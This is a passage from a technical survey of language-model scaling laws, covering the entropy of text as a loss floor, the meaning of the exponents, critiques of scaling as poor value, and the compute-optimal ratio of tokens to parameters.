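Human guesses therefore give another upper bound on the entropy, but a loose one. Estimating the true probabilities directly would require thousands of people to continue each passage, because a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would rarely appear in a smaller sample.

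A model's loss on unseen text is a better upper bound on the entropy. KL divergence cannot be negative, so the entropy is at most the lowest loss any model has reached, apart from sampling error. No model's loss gives a lower bound, so measurements can show that a proposed floor is too high but not that it is too low.

### Fitted floors in practice

A good fit with a constant term does not prove that a floor exists. Sparse autoencoders provide a test case because the theoretical floor of their reconstruction error is known to be zero. These networks rebuild a language model's internal activations from a few active units at a time. With infinitely many units, there could be one for every possible activation, so a single active unit would be enough to rebuild it exactly.

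Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with up to 16 million units on GPT-4 activations. They saw no clear reason to expect a floor on the error, but adding a constant substantially improved their fits. Their fitted floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k), where k is the number of active units. With 32 active units, the floor is 20% of the error from always predicting the average activation.

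Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, which an autoencoder learns so slowly that the exponent for that part is close to zero. A term that shrinks that slowly looks like a constant over any range an experiment can cover. Text differs from activations, and its entropy is probably above zero, but a constant fitted to language model losses could also include patterns that models learn very slowly.

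Another check is to compare an extrapolated floor with the best losses models have reached. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) needed a floor value to study how much of the reducible loss appears as disagreement between models. They measured loss per byte, which removes most of the tokeniser problem. In English text, a byte is nearly always one character.

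| Text and context | Extrapolated floor, bits per byte | Best loss measured, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages, up to 512 bytes | 0.593 | 0.638 (Kimi-K2-Base) |
| Web pages from August 2026, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.458 | 0.481 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base) |

In both rows the best open model is within 8% of the floor. If the extrapolations are right, these models have little left to gain on that text with so little context. The second row gives a reason to doubt them, because floors from 0.375 to 0.508 fitted its losses acceptably, even though DeepSeek's model had already reached 0.481. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cut the range off at 0.481, but the fit could not have ruled out the higher floors without DeepSeek's result.

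A third floor was higher than a measured loss. In one comparison on C4, a collection of web text from 2019, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used an earlier asymptote of 0.630 bits per byte, although they had measured 0.602 for another open model, GLM-4.5-Base. That model may have seen some of the test text in training, which would lower its loss without providing evidence about the text's entropy. They used pages from August 2026 for their main results to reduce this risk.

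They call the uncertain floor the most important limitation of their work. In one analysis, the share of reducible loss that appears as disagreement rose with model size at all three positive floors they tried. With a floor of zero, the share fell in all four families of public models.

### Whether entropy keeps falling with context

The two rows of the table differ partly because a longer context makes the next character easier to predict. How far this effect extends has been in dispute since about 1950, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a text one character at a time. He used their guesses to bound the entropy of a character given the ones before it, and thought this entropy levelled off after about 100 characters.

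In 1990, the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's data on logarithmic axes. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* recounts that all the points fitted a square-root law, with the total entropy of a passage growing as the square root of its length. The entropy of each further character would then fall toward zero as one over the square root of the context length. For a stationary source, one whose statistics do not change over time, a limit of zero means that the entire past determines the next character.

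*Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) describes this as a minority position, since most researchers suppose that the limit is positive. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, calls Hilberg's evidence meagre because it stopped at 100 characters, and states the hypothesis in a weaker form that allows any limit h:

H(t) ≈ ht + At^β

Here H(t) is the total entropy of t tokens, and β is between 0 and 1. The entropy of the next token exceeds h by an amount proportional to t^(β−1). With Hilberg's β of 0.5, quadrupling the context halves this excess. Dębowski reports later estimates of β near 0.8, obtained by running compression software on very large collections of text. At that value, halving the excess takes 32 times as much context, so the excess shrinks too slowly to be easily distinguished from a permanent one.

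Language models have extended Shannon's game to much longer contexts. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the loss per character of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as the context grew. On C4, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, and three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. On poetry, the loss did seem to level off, at a higher value.

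Scheibner and colleagues consider the results consistent with a limit of zero, although the decline is much slower than Shannon's data suggested. They also describe an alternative in which a long context mainly helps a model identify something constant throughout a text, such as its topic. The entropy would then level off at a positive value, which they put at less than half a bit per character. It is unclear from the measurements which is right, because they are upper bounds and the models may be making poor use of distant text. When Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model, its predictions with short contexts soon stopped improving, while those with long contexts continued to improve, but much more slowly.

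For scaling laws, how entropy falls with added context matters more than the limit it approaches. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) states that an ideal predictor's loss equals the entropy of the next token given the available context, and approaches the long-run entropy per token only as that context grows without limit. Kaplan and colleagues gave most of their models 1,024 tokens of context, so even a perfect estimate of E from those models would not be a floor on the loss of a model with a whole book as context.

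### From a conjecture to "the entropy of language"

The limit reading began with the point where the 2020 scaling laws for compute and data cross. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in natural-language data. Its loss of 1.7 nats per token would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of language.

Tokens in their data averaged 4.3 characters, so a loss of 1.7 nats per token is 2.45 bits per token, or 0.57 bits per character. They called the figures highly uncertain and gave a margin of error of ten times more or less compute for the crossing. Their compute law puts the loss at about 1.5 nats (0.51 bits per character) with ten times more compute, and about 1.9 nats (0.64 bits per character) with ten times less.

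DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's 0.481 bits per byte is below that range. The comparison is rough, because the web pages are different and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left out the first 64 tokens of each passage, which are the hardest to predict. But the context length was about the same, and the result does not support 0.57 as a floor.

Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues interpreted the fitted constant, the irreducible loss, as the entropy of the data, and the reducible loss as the KL divergence. Under this interpretation, the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted for language is an estimate of the entropy of text.

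By 2023 the qualifications were becoming less prominent. Arora and Goyal write that the constant captures the entropy of language and that no model, however good, can achieve a lower loss on a large corpus. They mention that the constant depends on the tokeniser, and they give the assumption about infinite scale in a footnote. But they incorrectly print its value as 1.61. The error doesn't affect their theory, which doesn't depend on the number, but a reader looking for a hard limit could easily copy it.

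### From a floor on loss to a limit on ability

Even if somebody established the entropy of a body of text, it wouldn't show how capable a model could become. Kaplan and colleagues explain why by imagining a string of random tokens added to each text. Nobody can predict random tokens, so the added tokens would raise every model's loss by the same amount.

In this invented example, the floor for real text is 1.70 nats. Adding one random token for every real one, drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 50,257, gives the following averages:

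| Test text | Floor | Model A | Model B | Improvement from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text only | 1.70 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 5% |
| Half real, half random | 6.26 | 6.41 | 6.36 | 0.8% |

Both rows describe the same models, with the same capabilities. In the second row, though, the floor makes up 98% of model A's loss, so model B looks like a negligible improvement. Kaplan and colleagues propose using the distance to the floor instead. By that measure, B removes a third of A's reducible loss in both rows. They add that even a small decrease in this distance could mean a significant improvement in quality. The 87% share of E in Chinchilla's predicted loss likewise reflects how unpredictable text is and doesn't measure how much Chinchilla still had to learn.

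People can be worse than a language model at predicting text and still be better at other tasks. In Shlegeris and colleagues' games, the players' loss was further above the irreducible term than GPT-2-large's, at a time when people were still better than far larger models at answering questions and writing code.

In July 2026, Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, tried to derive limits on task performance from the same entropy. A task has a prompt X, a reference output Y, and a hidden context C, which is information that bears on the output but is missing from the prompt. The reliability ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about Y that the prompt removes:

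R* = 1 − H(Y|X) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the reference output before anyone sees the prompt, and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains afterwards. A model computes its answer from the prompt and some random numbers, so the answer cannot contain more information about Y than the prompt does, however large the model is.

This is correct, but "reliability" here means only agreement with one particular reference text. Thousands of different programs can sort a list, and the choice between them is entropy even though all of them work. Majumdar acknowledges this and puts the ceiling for fully specified code at 1, once all programs that do the same job count as the same answer. For such tasks, the loss can have a high floor even though perfect output is possible, because E includes the entropy of choosing between equivalent programs, down to their variable names.

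Majumdar proves that giving a model more information, such as search results, worked examples or tool output, can also raise the ceiling, until only subjective disagreement remains. For example, a request for a contract clause may not say which country's law applies, and the original ceiling no longer limits a model that asks the user. Facts that are the same in every case, such as the boiling point of water, add nothing to H(Y|X), so a model that learned them in pretraining loses nothing when the prompt omits them.

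A further result turns the ceiling into a minimum rate of failure:

failure rate ≥ (H(Y) − ln 2M) / (n ln V) − R*

Here n is the length of the output in tokens, V is the size of the vocabulary, and M is the largest number of reference answers that a single output could match closely enough to count as correct. For a 100-token answer with an entropy of 1.7 nats per token, a vocabulary of 50,257 and only one acceptable wording, the first term is 169 divided by 1,082, or 0.16. Once the prompt removes 16% of the uncertainty, the minimum failure rate is zero or below, so the bound rules nothing out. Majumdar notes that the bound is trivial for tasks whose output is nearly determined.

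The paper's argument about long answers is more forceful, but it rests on stronger assumptions. If each token has at least a 0.1% chance of being a fatal error, at most 37% of 1,000-token answers can be acceptable. This assumes that later tokens can't repair earlier mistakes. A model that checks and corrects its working before giving a final answer breaks this assumption, and Majumdar shows that a checker which catches and replaces errors slows the decline in acceptable answers as length grows.

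Majumdar compares benchmarks as evidence that ceilings differ between tasks, measuring saturation by how close the fifth-best score is to the best. On most writing benchmarks, the top five scores are close together but well below the maximum. On the mathematics benchmarks where the top scores are similarly close, they are nearly perfect. A cluster below the maximum does not necessarily mark a ceiling, because the models could score alike if they had similar training or if the graders could not tell good writing from very good writing. Majumdar says that the ceiling is not directly observable and leaves open how to estimate it.

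## The exponents and the meaning of diminishing returns

Many critics who expect loss to keep falling base their arguments on the exponents rather than on E, the floor below which loss cannot fall. The exponents determine how much more scale each further reduction in loss requires. Critics have taken the small published exponents as proof that scaling is a poor investment, while executives have cited the same curves to justify investing ever more.

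### What an exponent measures

If loss falls as a power of compute with exponent κ, then multiplying compute by m multiplies the loss by m^−κ. Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent is 0.050, and their formula has no floor, so the exponent applies to the whole loss. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20 times the compute, which is about a million.

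In the Hoffmann formula, the exponents apply only to the reducible loss. Halving the size term takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving both terms takes 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91, times the compute. If a developer always splits the budget in the best way, the two terms stay in a fixed proportion and shrink together. The reducible loss then has a single compute exponent:

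κ = αβ / (α + β) = 0.0952 / 0.62 ≈ 0.154

Ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss.

So one formula gives a factor of a million and the other about 90, although both describe similar models trained on similar text. The table shows the Hoffmann formula, with the published constants, at four compute budgets. The last column gives the exponent a researcher would find near each budget by treating the whole loss as a power law with no floor. This exponent equals κ times the reducible share of the loss.

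| Compute (operations) | Reducible loss | Whole loss | Apparent exponent of whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.85 | 3.54 | 0.080 |
| 2 × 10²⁰ | 0.82 | 2.51 | 0.050 |
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 0.24 | 1.93 | 0.019 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.11 | 1.80 | 0.009 |

At 2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is within the range of Kaplan and colleagues' runs, the apparent exponent is 0.050, the same as theirs. The exact match is partly luck, because the two groups used different text and tokens, but it shows that 0.050 and 0.154 can describe the same curve. With ten times Chinchilla's compute, the 2020 formula predicts that the total loss will fall by 11%, while the Hoffmann formula predicts a fall of only 3.7%, despite its larger exponent. Under the Hoffmann formula, no amount of compute can halve Chinchilla's loss, because half of 1.93 is well below E.

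κ also depends on the loss floor fitted with it. Epoch AI's refit to the same models and losses gives a κ of 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute instead of 91.

These compute exponents assume that model size and data grow together. Kaplan and colleagues warned that returns diminish if only one of them grows. Under the Hoffmann formula, giving Chinchilla infinitely many parameters but the same 1.4 trillion training tokens would remove only 0.08 of its 0.25 nats of reducible loss.

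In the ordinary sense, every curve of this kind shows "diminishing returns", because each additional unit of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Even successive multiplications of compute lower it by less, measured in nats. Starting from Chinchilla's budget, the first tenfold increase removes 0.07 nats and the second removes 0.05. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short post on gwern.net, argues that the phrase should instead mean results worse than the known power laws predict. By that definition, a company whose new model falls exactly on its curve has not seen diminishing returns. Critics of scaling usually mean the phrase in the ordinary sense, but readers can easily think they are reporting that the trend has broken.

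### What determines the exponents

If researchers knew why the exponents have the values they do, forecasters would know whether to treat them as fixed. The most common explanation is that text contains a few very common patterns and an enormous number of rare ones. *Effective Frontiers* turns this idea into a formula. Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common pattern is proportional to k^−s, with s greater than 1. A model trained on D examples has probably met every pattern with a frequency above about 1/D, which means roughly the first D^(1/s) patterns. Its reducible loss is the total frequency of all the others:

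reducible loss ∝ D^−(s−1)/s

If s is 1.5, the exponent is 1/3, and halving the reducible loss takes 8 times the data. If s is 1.2, rare patterns make up more of the text, so the exponent is only 1/6 and halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the data. If a pattern must appear m times in the training data before a model learns it, the model needs about m times as much data to reach the same loss, but the exponent does not change.

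This derivation assumes that the patterns are independent and that models learn them in order of frequency. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), a blog post, argues informally for the same view, that scaling laws come from increasingly rare features in natural data and have little to do with model design. But nobody has a list of the patterns. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) found that the frequencies of individual tokens fall with an s of 0.935 in one collection of text and 0.944 in another. The formula above needs an s greater than 1, so by these measurements the patterns cannot simply be words.

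*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós et al., 2026) avoids the problem by using two measurable statistics. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which the paper models as n^−b. The second is how quickly the entropy of the next token approaches its limit as the number n of preceding tokens grows, which it models as n^−g.

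The argument has three steps. In a training set of D tokens, random sampling noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√D. A model can therefore learn to use tokens only up to a distance n* at which the correlation is about as strong as the noise, and n* grows as D^(1/2b). If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its remaining excess loss comes from ignoring everything further back. That excess is proportional to (n*)^−g, which gives

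L − limit ∝ D^−g/(2b)

No constants need to be fitted to the training runs. Cagnetta and colleagues measured a g of 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.265 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. If b were exactly 1, the exponents would be 0.16 and 0.13. The team then trained models of two common designs from scratch on different amounts of text from each collection, and the loss fell at very close to the predicted rate, especially for models with long contexts.

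This is the best evidence so far that the text largely sets the data exponent, but it covers only two small collections and only training runs limited by data alone. Long contexts are too varied to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated g from the losses of trained models, though three different designs gave consistent values. They also assume that a model learns short-range structure quickly, which they expect to be false for shallow networks and simple word-counting models. So even in their theory, the exponent depends on the learning method as well as the text.

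Other theories explain how loss falls with model size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) explains it through superposition. A language model has to represent far more words and concepts than it has internal dimensions, so their representations must overlap. Liu and colleagues trained small networks to compress and rebuild lists of features, and used a training setting to control how much the representations overlapped. When a network represented only the most common features, the loss curve depended on how frequent the features were. When it represented all of them with overlaps, the loss fell in inverse proportion to the network's width, m, over a wide range of frequencies, because the squared overlaps between many vectors sharing m dimensions average about 1/m.

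In real language models, the number of parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width if depth grows in proportion to width. A loss inversely proportional to width is therefore inversely proportional to the number of parameters to the power 1/3, which is close to Hoffmann and colleagues' α of 0.34. Liu and colleagues also tested their prediction on four families of open models and found a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted value of 1.

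But a theory of rare patterns can also produce an exponent of 1/3, as it does when s = 1.5. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that matching an exponent does not identify the mechanism behind it, and suggests testing whether the overlaps predict how loss responds to changes in width or feature frequencies. Cagnetta and colleagues mention other experiments in which power laws appeared even though the data, such as random walks on a network, had no obvious power-law structure. No theory yet lets a forecaster calculate the compute exponent of a large commercial model before anyone trains it.

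### Better data and better algorithms

If exponents depend on the data, developers can change them by choosing the data. Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022, in theory and in practice, that careful selection of training examples can make error fall faster than a power law. With random sampling, a growing share of each new batch repeats what the model has already learned. A good selection method reduces this repetition by picking examples that add new information.

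*Effective Frontiers* describes this kind of pruning as making the tail of rare patterns lighter, which raises s. If pruning raised s from 1.2 to 1.5, halving the reducible loss would take 8 times the data instead of 64. This result is theoretical. A curve measured on pruned text also describes a different and perhaps easier prediction problem, so its floor and exponent can both change without the model getting better at ordinary text.

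Changes to the data can also do harm. Enoch and Dohmatob cite earlier work by Dohmatob and others on training with model-generated text. Such text can leave out rare events, and more data or larger models may then not bring the usual improvement.

In the Forethought essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that better algorithms improve only the coefficient in front of the scaling curve and leave the way it scales unchanged. He cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together they multiply "effective compute" by 12 a year.

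If he is right that κ is 0.154, a year of algorithmic progress removes 16% of the reducible loss at the same compute, and a fourfold increase in compute removes 19%. Together they remove 32%. At that pace the reducible loss would halve in less than two years, with no change in the exponent.

The claim that algorithms never change the exponent is less certain. In Liu and colleagues' small networks, the exponent depended on how the network arranged its representations. In *Effective Frontiers*, the exponent for model size includes a factor for how efficiently a design uses its parameters. A change in the exponent would be hard to detect, because over a limited range of compute a steeper curve can look much like a lower one. Ord himself ends his essay by raising the possibility that someone will discover a learning method with much better returns to scale.

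A fitted exponent describes one training recipe, so developers who change their data and algorithms from one model to the next are moving between curves. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026 could come from more compute, a lower coefficient or a larger exponent.

### The case that scaling is a bad bargain

Ord's essay states the pessimistic reading most clearly. He looks at Kaplan and colleagues' chart of loss against compute, where loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ petaflop-days, a factor of a million. He defines accuracy as one divided by loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. With an exponent of 0.050, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. The data required grows as roughly the 11th power and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists seldom call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow at anything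 like that rate. Ord concludes that the scaling laws are impressively smooth and long-lasting, but are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

The arithmetic is correct, but the 20th power depends on how Ord defines accuracy. A loss of 6 nats means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.25%, and a loss of 3 nats means about 5%. By that probability, the same million-fold increase in compute makes the model 20 times better instead of twice as good, so compute grows as about the 4.6th power of the probability over this range. If accuracy means one divided by reducible loss, the Hoffmann constants give a power of 6.5. Compute requirements rise steeply under all three definitions, but the power varies too much between them to show by itself whether the improvement is worth the money.

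Ord also says that the Chinchilla results, if anything, make matters worse, because their curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. Any curve with a positive floor bends this way when the chart shows the whole loss, as the falling exponents in the table above illustrate. Subtracting the floor makes the Hoffmann formula a straight line again, because each tenfold increase in compute removes the same 30% of the reducible loss at any budget.

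The more important part of Ord's argument is about inputs. At the growth rates he cites, a million-fold increase in effective compute takes about 5.6 years. Better algorithms would provide a factor of about 460, and developers would have to provide the remaining factor of about 2,300 by using more computation. Ord argues that nobody can keep multiplying chips, electricity and text like this for long, and that progress will lose much of what drives it when they stop. This argument does not depend on the definition of accuracy or on the exact exponent.

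He made this clearer in February 2026 in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), where he wrote that he was generally neutral on whether the scaling laws for pretraining would continue to hold, and that adding chips could stop producing useful gains even if they did. He expected scaling's contribution to AI progress to roughly halve, with an appreciable slowdown in 2027 or later, but said new forms of scaling might replace the old ones. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reader's post, summarises the original essay as predicting that progress will hit a wall fairly quickly unless AI speeds up its own research or a new kind of scaling arrives. That claim is stronger than Ord's, and the scaling laws alone do not support it.

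The faster fall in loss during 2026 counts against Ord's view that progress from pretraining was slowing. His main prediction is for 2027 and after, so it can't be tested yet.

*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) is more pessimistic, based on a comparison between language models and computer simulations. In a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times the work, which scientists already consider demanding. Coveney and Succi treat a language model's loss as the same kind of error. Cutting it to a tenth takes 10¹⁰ times the resources with an exponent of 0.1, which they call generous, and 10²⁰ times the computing power with the compute exponent of 0.05. They conclude that making language models reliable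 enough for science by adding resources is intractable.

They formally define a "wall" as a negative exponent, where more resources make a model worse, rather than as a floor, and they say that language models have not reached that point. They object that the exponents, though positive, are so small that improvement takes too many resources. This is a reasonable concern for anyone who needs very small errors, but the figure of 10²⁰ does not measure the resources needed to achieve small errors in science.

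To meet their tenfold target, a model with a loss of 2 nats would have to reach 0.2 nats. On ordinary text, that would mean predicting nearly every word choice of writers whose work it has never seen. Under the Hoffmann formula, no amount of compute would achieve this, and scientific work doesn't require it. Cutting the reducible loss to a tenth takes about 3.3 million times the compute with the published Hoffmann constants and about 400,000 times with the refitted ones. Both figures are more than ten trillion times smaller than 10²⁰.

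Coveney and Succi acknowledge much of the difficulty. They call loss a "pseudo-metric", say that small mistakes in predicting the next word often have no consequences, and note that a lower loss does not necessarily mean better answers. They maintain that the difference between loss and error would disappear if models had to perform quantitative scientific tasks. But they do not measure how errors on such tasks fall with compute, and their 10²⁰ comes entirely from an exponent for predicting web text. They also describe systems in which a language model proposes ideas and other software checks them, and such a system can become more reliable without any change in the model's loss.

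*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) responds to critics who objected that the analysis ignored the floor, and argues that a floor doesn't change the conclusion. Succi and colleagues add a floor to a power law with an exponent of 1/3 and calculate the "running exponent" of the whole loss, the quantity in the last column of the table above. A floor of 1% of the starting loss dominates the curve once the resource has grown well beyond a million times its starting value. Large models are far past that point, so their running exponents are small. The paper concludes that the exponent of 1/3 is irrelevant to today's models.

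The calculation is sound, but a running exponent depends on how unpredictable the test text is as well as on how fast the model learns. For a model with a loss of 2.00 nats and a floor of 1.70, adding one random token to the test text for every real one would cut the running exponent to about a sixth of its value, without changing the model or its training costs. Because the running exponent can change this much when only the test changes, it cannot show that a technology is unsustainable.

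Succi and colleagues also argue from a theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan in which the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the data. The 4/d comes from dividing a d-dimensional cube into N small cells, each with sides of length N^(−1/d), and approximating a smooth function by a linear one in every cell. The squared error shrinks as the fourth power of the side length, or N^(−4/d). Succi and colleagues put d at around 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04, and they say any data with d above 40 will have an exponent below 0.1. They expect still smaller exponents for rougher data.

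This argument has two problems. First, the error in the derivation goes to zero as N grows, so the formula should apply to the reducible loss, where Hoffmann and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.34 for model size. That is more than eight times the predicted value. Second, Succi and colleagues introduce 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, and a lower bound cannot show that an exponent is small.

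Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of scaling, raised a different objection in Fortune (2025), where he recalled warning in March 2022 that the measures that had improved with scale were the wrong ones. If he is right, the objection weakens any forecast of rapid progress that rests on loss alone. It also weakens the calculations of Ord and of Coveney and Succi, because the resources needed to halve loss would be a poor measure of those needed to improve ability.

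### Loss, intelligence and the logarithm

The optimistic reading depends on the same connection between loss and ability. In his February 2025 post *Three Observations*, Altman writes that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the economic value of a steady rise in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He adds that developers can apparently spend arbitrary amounts of money and get "continuous and predictable gains", and he cites the accuracy of the scaling laws over many orders of magnitude as support.

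Those laws describe loss, which is a power law in compute. Whether capability is logarithmic in compute depends on how loss converts into capability. The table applies the published Hoffmann constants to compute budgets above Chinchilla's and shows three possible conversions.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Whole loss | Nats removed | Halvings of reducible loss | 1 / reducible loss (Chinchilla = 1) |
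|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.81 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 0.18 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.72 | 0.21 | 3.1 | 8.3 |

If capability means the number of nats removed, it is approaching a ceiling of 0.24. If it means the number of times the reducible loss has halved, it grows as the logarithm of compute, as Altman says. If it means one divided by the reducible loss, it doubles with each hundredfold increase in compute and has no ceiling. All three columns describe the same models, and the scaling law gives no reason to prefer one over the others. Scores on actual tasks follow other curves, which researchers have to measure separately.

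Altman's formula also covers the resources used to run a model, which neither the 2020 laws nor the Hoffmann formula includes. A chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model in 2024, which Ord reproduces, gives the formula better support. It shows that accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition for school students rises in roughly a straight line as compute grows by equal factors, both in training and in answering. This is the relationship Altman describes, measured directly on a task. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line on one test has to end, and a claim about intelligence in general needs evidence from many tests of increasing difficulty.

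Ord and Altman largely agree about the shape of the curve. If multiplying resources by the same factor always brings the same gain, then steady gains require exponentially rising costs. Ord emphasises the costs, while Altman argues that the gains are worth them. Ord says early supporters such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei were enthusiastic because they saw that a company could afford to make its training runs thousands of times larger, and that a system able to do much of the world's work would repay the expense.

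Altman's case for unlimited investment therefore depends on his claim about value. Suppose that every tenfold increase in resources adds one point of intelligence. Value keeps pace with spending if each point multiplies economic value by ten, but if each point only triples it, the return per dollar falls by 70% at each step. If value grows faster than exponentially, as Altman claims, the multiplier keeps rising and would eventually justify any cost. He offers no measurement of this growth, and a scaling law can't provide one because it doesn't include prices or customers.

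A single very good answer can be worth far more than many adequate ones, as the reader notes in the post on Ord's series. Spending $100,000 on an answer may be worthwhile if it solves an open research problem that a $100 attempt could not. Most everyday uses have no such threshold, so the higher cost makes the model less attractive.

In the February 2026 thread, a reader asked Ord about charts from OpenAI showing that its compute and revenue had both roughly tripled each year. If the growth in compute caused the growth in revenue, revenue would scale with compute with an exponent of about 1, which is 20 times the exponent of 0.05 for loss in the 2020 law. Ord accepted the figures but doubted that compute explained the revenue, since revenue also depends on competitors, prices and the supply of new customers. He thought it more likely that rising revenue was paying for the compute, and he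 did not believe that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue.

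## The compute-optimal ratio of data to model size

The exponents also determine how a developer should divide a training budget between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues' answer of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb across the field. However, that ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed budget, and it doesn't account for the cost of running the model or the amount of text available.

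### Deriving the optimum

Because C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a budget of C who picks a model size N has also picked the number of tokens, D = C/(6N). The Hoffmann formula then depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises, because a larger model leaves enough compute for fewer tokens. At the lowest point the two changes cancel. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by N gives

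αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. If one of them helped more, the developer could improve the model by moving compute towards it. Combining the condition with the budget gives the best size and the best amount of text:

N* = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The best ratio is therefore

D*/N* = (1/G²)(C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

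Compute drops out of the last formula only if α and β are equal. The best number of tokens per parameter rises with the budget if α is larger and falls if β is larger. A constant ratio is therefore an empirical finding about the two exponents, not a requirement of the formula. The ratio is also very sensitive to those exponents, because C/6 has more than 20 digits and even a small power of it is large.

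### The answer at Chinchilla's budget

Training Gopher took 5.76 × 10²³ operations, and Hoffmann and colleagues planned Chinchilla for the same budget. The table shows the derivation's results for three sets of constants: the published values, the same values before rounding, and the Epoch AI refit.

| Constants | Best size | Best amount of text | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per parameter at 100 times the budget |
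|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 | 145 |
| Before rounding | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 | 88 |
| Refit | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 16 |

Putting the published constants into the published formula gives a ratio more than four times the famous 20 tokens per parameter. The figure of 20 came from Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. In one, they fitted parabolas at fixed compute budgets. In the other, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. This last method gave an optimum of about 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens for Gopher's compute budget, while the fitted formula gave 40 billion parameters. They chose a size for Chinchilla near the top of this range.

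In the projections from the method that compared training curves, the ratio stays between 20 and 22 for models from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters. Most of that range is extrapolation, since the largest model in the study had about 16 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the best model size grew a little more slowly at high compute budgets than a power law would predict, and warned that they might still be overestimating how large the biggest models should be.

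The three recommendations differ much less in loss than in ratio. If the refit is right, reaching the same loss takes about 26% more compute with the split in the first row than with the best split, about 13% more with the split in the second row, and about 90% more with a model of Gopher's size.

### Why the 2020 and 2022 laws disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended using most additional compute to make models larger. In their fit, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the amount of text as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, they would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues would multiply both by about 3.2. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the 2020 constants imply a model with several hundred billion parameters trained on roughly 200 billion tokens, or less than half a token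 per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every run, so short runs ended before the final phase of small adjustments and looked worse than they should have. Two groups tested this explanation in 2024, and both found that other causes mattered more.

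Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to how the two studies counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the parameters that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. This hardly matters in a large model, but their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and in the smaller ones the embeddings make up most of the total. Pearce and Song found that the total is close to

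N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

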